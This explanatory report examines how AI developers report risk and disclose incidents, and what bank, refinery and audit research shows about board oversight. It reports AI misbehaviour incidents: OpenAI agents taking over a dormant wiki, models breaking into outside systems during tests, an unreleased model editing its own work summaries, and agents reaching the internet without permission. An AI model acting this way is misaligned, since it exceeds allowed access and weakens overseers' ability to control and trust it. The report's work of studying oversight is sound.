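A Claude model searched every message people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but finding none in a sample of 30 is still consistent with up to about 35 such conversations among the 378. Staff also depended on the model to flag the right conversations.

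METR's review of the February report could not have caught the mistake, because the review covered only the section on automated research. Even a reviewer of the biology section might have missed it, since the report did not mention the platforms. The auditors in the invented release audit had the same problem with the nine updates missing from the approval list. Reviewers and the board committee both need a separate list of everywhere a model runs.

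Anthropic voluntarily corrected its rating in public and warned that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. This openness is good evidence that publication can work as intended. It is also evidence that the board received a wrong rating in February and that the correction took six months.

### What readers can't see

Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in a public report and give a brief reason where it can. The table of contents of the February report, for instance, lists an appendix that Anthropic removed entirely. But readers get no such notice of material that the drafters never included. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the 186-page August report revealed a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. thezvi gave the company credit for this only on the assumption that it had not silently omitted the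 worst.

Anthropic gave one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for anything the draft section on misalignment had misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes. It wrote that the section was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of one of the most informative incidents about the models' behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the details.

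A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, especially when the report is about whether such models can be trusted. But the model could search internal messages, which OpenAI's outside assessors cannot do. Its review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Directors should have heard about that dispute from the people involved.

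Outsiders without access have a harder time checking what a company reports. In September 2026, Texas congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Casar asked which models and dates the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Without those answers, which directors can demand, readers can't tell how much of the company's testing the count of three covers.

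### System cards and framework reports

Other developers rely more on system cards, also called model cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. Google supplements its cards with longer reports under its safety framework, such as the 217-page report for Gemini 4 Argon. California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal backing by requiring large developers, when they release a new frontier model, to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

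| Document | What it covers | When it appears | What a board could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | The company's released models and its riskiest internal ones | Every three to six months | Systems the drafters did not consider |
| System card from OpenAI or Google | One model and its safeguards | At release | Models the company keeps for itself; changes after release |
| Google's framework report | One model's most serious risks, in more detail | With a major model | How the company as a whole manages risk |
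| OpenAI's incident report | One case of unexpected behaviour | After an internal review | How often such behaviour occurs |

System cards are timely, and outsiders can compare the scores in them with their own tests of the released model. They can't do this for a model the company doesn't release. Risk reports cover some unreleased models but go out of date. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July, so its information could be more than six months old when the next report comes out.

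Anthropic promises a report within six months, so anyone can tell whether it is late. OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its governance framework that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which nobody could prove false. The Model Report that both companies must submit to the EU's AI Office has stricter requirements than either kind of public document, but the public may never see it.

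### OpenAI's policy on disclosing incidents

In early September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. OpenAI had known and decided not to disclose it. The company said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The EU Code did not clearly settle whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and the takeover fitted neither category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

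OpenAI published its new policy on 16 September as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public. The safety and alignment teams then assess it and put it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
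- It allows 12 business days if the case needs a minor investigation.
- Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed timetable.

In each report, OpenAI explains what happened, what harm resulted, how it discovered the incident and what it will do next. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. The delays could be long, since the oldest case in the first six reports dated from October 2025.

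The new deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can sometimes check them, for example when a victim knows the date of an incident. But the most serious cases will probably need the longest investigations, and those have no deadline. Technical staff also decide whether to publish, so a case they reject may never reach the public or the board. The safety committee could ask for a quarterly list of every case rejected or still under investigation.

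The reports also don't show whether the problem is growing. In one case, OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had edited the summaries it used to continue its work. That number would be much more alarming out of 100 than out of ten million. OpenAI warns that its reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs, but a committee could ask for the total.

### Grading the safety frameworks

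Outsiders also grade the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, making 780 judgements. For each one they published the score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can challenge a particular grade. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

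Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards. The gap between the median score and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Companies could close much of the governance gap without any scientific advance, since companies in other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or give auditors a reporting line.

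Such studies grade companies on what they disclose, not on what they do. Microsoft's 50% for internal audit, for example, is based on a mention in its framework and doesn't measure the quality of its auditors' work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its practice and that scoring involves judgement. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study, so its 34% describes a document no longer in force.

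The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, assesses more than frameworks in its AI Safety Index. One of the index's six domains is governance and accountability, and the institute draws on companies' survey answers as well as public documents. No company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence and has criticised Anthropic in particular, so readers may want to check the evidence behind a grade. A board could use either exercise as a list of questions, but a higher grade next year might mean only that the company had improved the document.

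### Whether regulators can police safety statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is looking into what AI companies tell the public. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

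The subpoenas do not mean that either company misled anyone. To prove deception, the FTC would need to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them. "Our filters run on all contractor traffic" would be easy to test against records. "We believe the risk is very low" is harder to test because it is an opinion, and Anthropic could have sincerely held it in February while missing an important fact.

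Even a successful case might cost a company little at first, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The inquiry could still help boards, because the FTC, unlike Casar and METR, can compel companies to produce internal documents that contradict public claims.

Other laws cover misleading statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and California separately accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Anthropic has been exposed to securities law since 19 November, when it raised more than $81 billion in its share offering (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Directors can be personally liable for a material falsehood in an offering document unless they made a reasonable investigation, so they have a much stronger legal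 reason to check the prospectus than a risk report on the company's website.

### Why legal risk could make companies say less

Precise statements are the easiest to prove false, so legal risk may discourage companies from making the statements that are most useful to a board. A company that publishes "the monitor covers 40% of agent activity" could face a claim if the figure was really 30%, and would be much safer publishing "we monitor our agents carefully". It can also protect itself by listing every possible danger, as lawyers tend to do in a prospectus. Anthropic warns investors that incidents could lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whether or not they cause real harm, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. The warning is useful, but a director can't learn from it which incidents are likely.

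Companies already appear to separate their voluntary promises from what the law can enforce. Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company covers its legal duties in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, says that Anthropic was the first developer to write a weaker "compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the weaker document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The reason may be innocent, since a global policy can't follow every legal definition in every state. But the separation could leave outsiders least able to enforce the most demanding promises.

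Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A company like Anthropic that corrects its own rating should be protected by the good-faith rule, although a court might still ask why nobody had checked the contractor platforms earlier. Lawmakers could also require specific figures, such as the share of internal AI activity that monitors cover, so that a company could not lower its legal risk by leaving them out.

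A board committee can already require management to provide the precise version of every public claim, along with the evidence for it and anything the lawyers removed. Some directors may not want this document on file, because it could later show what they knew. But without it, they would be relying on text that lawyers edited to protect the company.

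## Whether board oversight and audit reduce risk in other industries

No frontier developer has had a safety committee, internal auditors and outside assessors for long enough to show whether they prevent disasters. Banks have had equivalents for decades, so researchers can compare well-run risk functions with weak ones. Factories and refineries provide more evidence, including a few randomised experiments.

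### Banks with stronger risk functions

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk controls of 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of US banking assets in 2007. Four of the six items in their index concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee responsible for risk meets more often than average and whether at least one of its independent members has worked in finance. In 69% of the yearly observations, no independent member of the committee had worked in finance.

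The measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, the falls in the following year were between 5.4% and 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. A typical fall of 4.7% would therefore shrink to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement.

Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Having fewer bad loans was associated mainly with better oversight by the board committee, and having higher profits with a more powerful chief risk officer.

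In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 American banks but knew whom the chief risk officer reported to at only 85. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, they found that share returns were about 24 percentage points higher than the rest at banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Only seven banks had the first arrangement and six the second, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result.

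Having a risk committee did not help if it rarely met. Among the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about five points higher. By these estimates, a committee had to meet seven times a year to be better than none, but the average one met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a committee, so the exact threshold means little.

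Studies conflict on whether directors' financial expertise protects banks. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more finance professionals on the board did no better in the crisis, and in some of their calculations did worse. But in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) report that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less. Both findings could be true, since directors need some knowledge of finance to challenge a bad investment, but those who know a lot may encourage management to take risks that shareholders like.

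### Whether cautious banks choose better oversight

A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and hire a strong chief risk officer, so strong risk officers and lower risk would be correlated even if the officers had no effect. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may strengthen its controls first, which would make good controls look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate these explanations. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture, and stronger controls still came before smaller losses. They also found that the banks hurt most by Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. This suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its controls, the explanation that would most weaken their main result.

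Their last main test used the average improvement in controls at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which should affect a bank's controls without directly changing its risk. Banks whose peers had improved tended to have stronger controls later, and the part of a bank's index predicted by its peers' improvement was still associated with smaller losses. The test fails if banks of similar size shared something else that affected their later risk. They conclude that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result, but think that both explanations matter in practice.

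Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid test of this kind. They measured governance in 2006, so the crisis could not have caused the differences in governance between banks. But a cautious culture could still have produced both the reporting line and the better returns.

### When the law required risk committees

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test because it forced some banks to set up risk committees they had not chosen to have. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

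In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), four economists compare banks that had to change their risk oversight under the law with large banks that already complied and with banks just too small to be covered. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk. The new committees and risk officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant effect in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few favourable results out of 120.

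*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the committees or risk officers. Comparing banks only before and after 2010 would have wrongly credited the committees with the drop.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that were legally required to adopt a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had relevant expertise. This result is mixed, however, because voluntary committees were associated with smaller extreme falls in the share price but larger everyday swings.

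The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, who described questioning management and speaking directly to the chief risk officer. This is weak evidence that the committees work, because few chairs would say their own committee simply approves what management proposes. Their complaint about time is more informative. Chairs across all the financial firms interviewed estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of committee meetings.

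These results don't prove that compulsory committees are useless. Some banks may have had no committee because the full board already monitored risk well, so they had little to gain from one.

### Auditors and misconduct

Research on internal audit is harder because companies rarely publish how good their auditors are. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) used confidential data from the Institute of Internal Auditors to score audit teams at 218 companies on factors such as experience, training and reporting lines. Companies with better teams showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers where internal audit was better, even after accounting for the quality of the board and the outside auditor.

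*Internal governance structures and earnings management* (Davidson, Goodwin-Stewart and Kent, 2005) found that, among 434 listed Australian companies, those with an internal audit function did not manipulate their profits significantly less than those without one. As with risk committees, the quality of the internal audit function seems to matter more than whether a company has one.

Schuett lists other studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and a decline in perceived risk. The decline in perceived risk is ambiguous, because managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not they are. Most of this research also has the same problem as the bank studies, since honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors.

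An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether making auditors more independent reduces pollution. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Under the usual rules, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Because the factories under the new rules were chosen at random, the difference cannot be explained by some factories already being more responsible.

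### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee, an internal audit department and an outside accounting firm that approved its accounts two weeks before the bank failed. It had invested customers' deposits in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

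In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and found that the board had not held senior leaders to account. Management's updates to directors also did not properly highlight the bank's difficulty in raising cash until November 2022, although conditions had been worsening for months. When the bank's own measures showed too much interest-rate risk, management changed the assumptions behind them, which lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk.

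The chief risk officer left the post in April 2022, and a successor did not start until January 2023. Interest rates rose quickly in those eight months. But the vacancy can't explain the original mistake, because the bank bought most of the securities in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. Frequent meetings did not prevent the bank's failure either. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, compared with seven the year before.

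Internal audit was weak too. In May 2022, ten months before the bank failed, Federal Reserve supervisors told it that its auditors did not challenge management enough or examine important risk functions soon enough. The supervisors also criticised the board and the risk management programme.

The supervisors were also slow. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve released preliminary findings from a new independent review, which concluded that they knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), it was unclear who had authority to decide, and some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar choice in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alert.

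Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings to Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 onwards and that none addressed its core financial risks (The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). The 2023 review lists findings from late 2021 on how the bank managed its cash, so Bowman may be excluding findings about plans and procedures. Either way, directors could learn very little from the number of findings about how much danger the bank was in.

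The new review is politically contentious. Unlike the earlier review, it concludes that the looser bank rules of 2018 did not cause the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it appears to "rewrite history". She had already objected to the firm that conducted the review because of the firm's links to Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision. The Federal Reserve has not published the full report. The dispute is mostly about the supervisors, and neither side defends the bank's board.

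### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP asked a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge safety, and had wrongly taken improvement in those rates as evidence that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

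Injury rates mostly count common accidents such as falls and cuts. Preventing those accidents, for example with handrails, does not fix hazards like the faulty gauge on a tower full of fuel that was one of the causes of the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although three workers died there that year.

BP audited its refineries, but the Baker panel found that the auditors mainly checked whether the required safety systems existed, and it questioned whether all the auditors were qualified. BP also failed to fix some problems that its audits had found. The board relied on what management told it, and the panel saw a wide gap between how well BP thought its safety systems worked and how well they actually worked. Refinery workers had a better sense of the danger, and consultants who surveyed them reported in January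 2005, two months before the explosion, that the workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe.

The panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years, and BP appointed one. The monitor's job covered BP's refineries but not its drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people.

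Like the Boeing and Blue Bell cases, Texas City can show how oversight fails but not how often, because no one appoints a panel to study refineries that have the same weaknesses but haven't exploded. There is better evidence that inspections prevent ordinary accidents. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% at workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random. But BP was already measuring accidents of this kind, and the study doesn't show whether inspections also prevent explosions like the one at Texas City.

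### Audit as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can comfort people without checking what matters to them. Auditors can't watch all of an organisation's work, so they check its systems for controlling the work. The organisation then produces records that auditors can check, and when the auditors approve them, outsiders feel reassured about the work itself. Because it is hard to see what an audit achieves, people often respond to a scandal by demanding more audits instead of asking why the last one failed.

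Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In one, a special department deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. In the other, staff change their work to suit whatever the auditors measure. BP's audits fit Power's general argument, since they confirmed that safety systems existed while the equipment remained dangerous.

Some critics think Power exaggerated. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey looked at British health care, policing and schools in *In Search of the Audit Society* (2000) and found a muddle of overlapping checks rather than a society organised around audit.

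Experiments provide stronger evidence that audits can change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. When officials told some villages that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing in those villages fell by about eight percentage points. Olken measured this partly by having engineers dig samples out of the finished roads.

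Power and the experimenters can both be right, because Power did not claim that every audit is empty. The experiments used physical checks, measuring smoke in Gujarat and digging up roads in Indonesia. An audit is much more likely to become a ritual if the auditors only read documents that the company wrote for them. The minimalist compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe is therefore the most likely to become one.

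### What should carry over to AI developers

Dodd–Frank is the closest precedent for the White House accord, which also calls for board committees. Judging by the banks, having such committees will probably not reduce risk much. Better results were associated with expertise, regular meetings and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. AI developers can copy all of these cheaply, but the evidence that they help is weaker than the evidence that a compulsory committee achieves little by itself.

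The Gujarat experiment has the strongest design and is directly relevant to the accord, under which companies hire their own auditors. It suggests that those auditors will be tempted to report what their clients want to hear. The remedy used in Gujarat would only partly work for AI companies. A second inspector there could check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Rechecks would work better for plain facts, such as which version of a model researchers tested or how much agent activity a monitor covers.

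An AI developer could easily repeat BP's mistake. A company may block more harmful requests every quarter and report this as progress on safety, but that figure is little evidence of whether its agents could break out of a test. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed a measure instead of reducing the risk, and the danger of this is probably greater in AI. Banks have had decades to settle how to measure interest-rate risk, and even BCBS 239 has not made their risk data reliable. An AI developer often has good scientific reasons to replace a test, so directors will find it harder to tell whether a new test is better or only makes the risk look smaller.

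The effect sizes in the bank studies should not carry over to AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year, so they had plenty of data on bad days at every bank. AI developers have no comparable record of losses. Suppose that each of the accord's six signatories has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that good oversight would halve it. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 55% without the oversight and 74% with it. That outcome would be more likely than not in both cases, and nobody could tell from it whether the committees had worked.

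Frontier AI developers also change far faster than most of the banks in these studies did. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its controls did not keep up. Frontier developers release major models several times a year, so a risk function that is adequate at the start of the year may not be by the end.

Researchers could learn sooner from near misses, such as AI agents getting onto the internet without permission, because these are much more common than disasters. Developers would have to count them the same way and report how much activity they had monitored. Otherwise, companies that monitored more closely would find more near misses and appear more dangerous.
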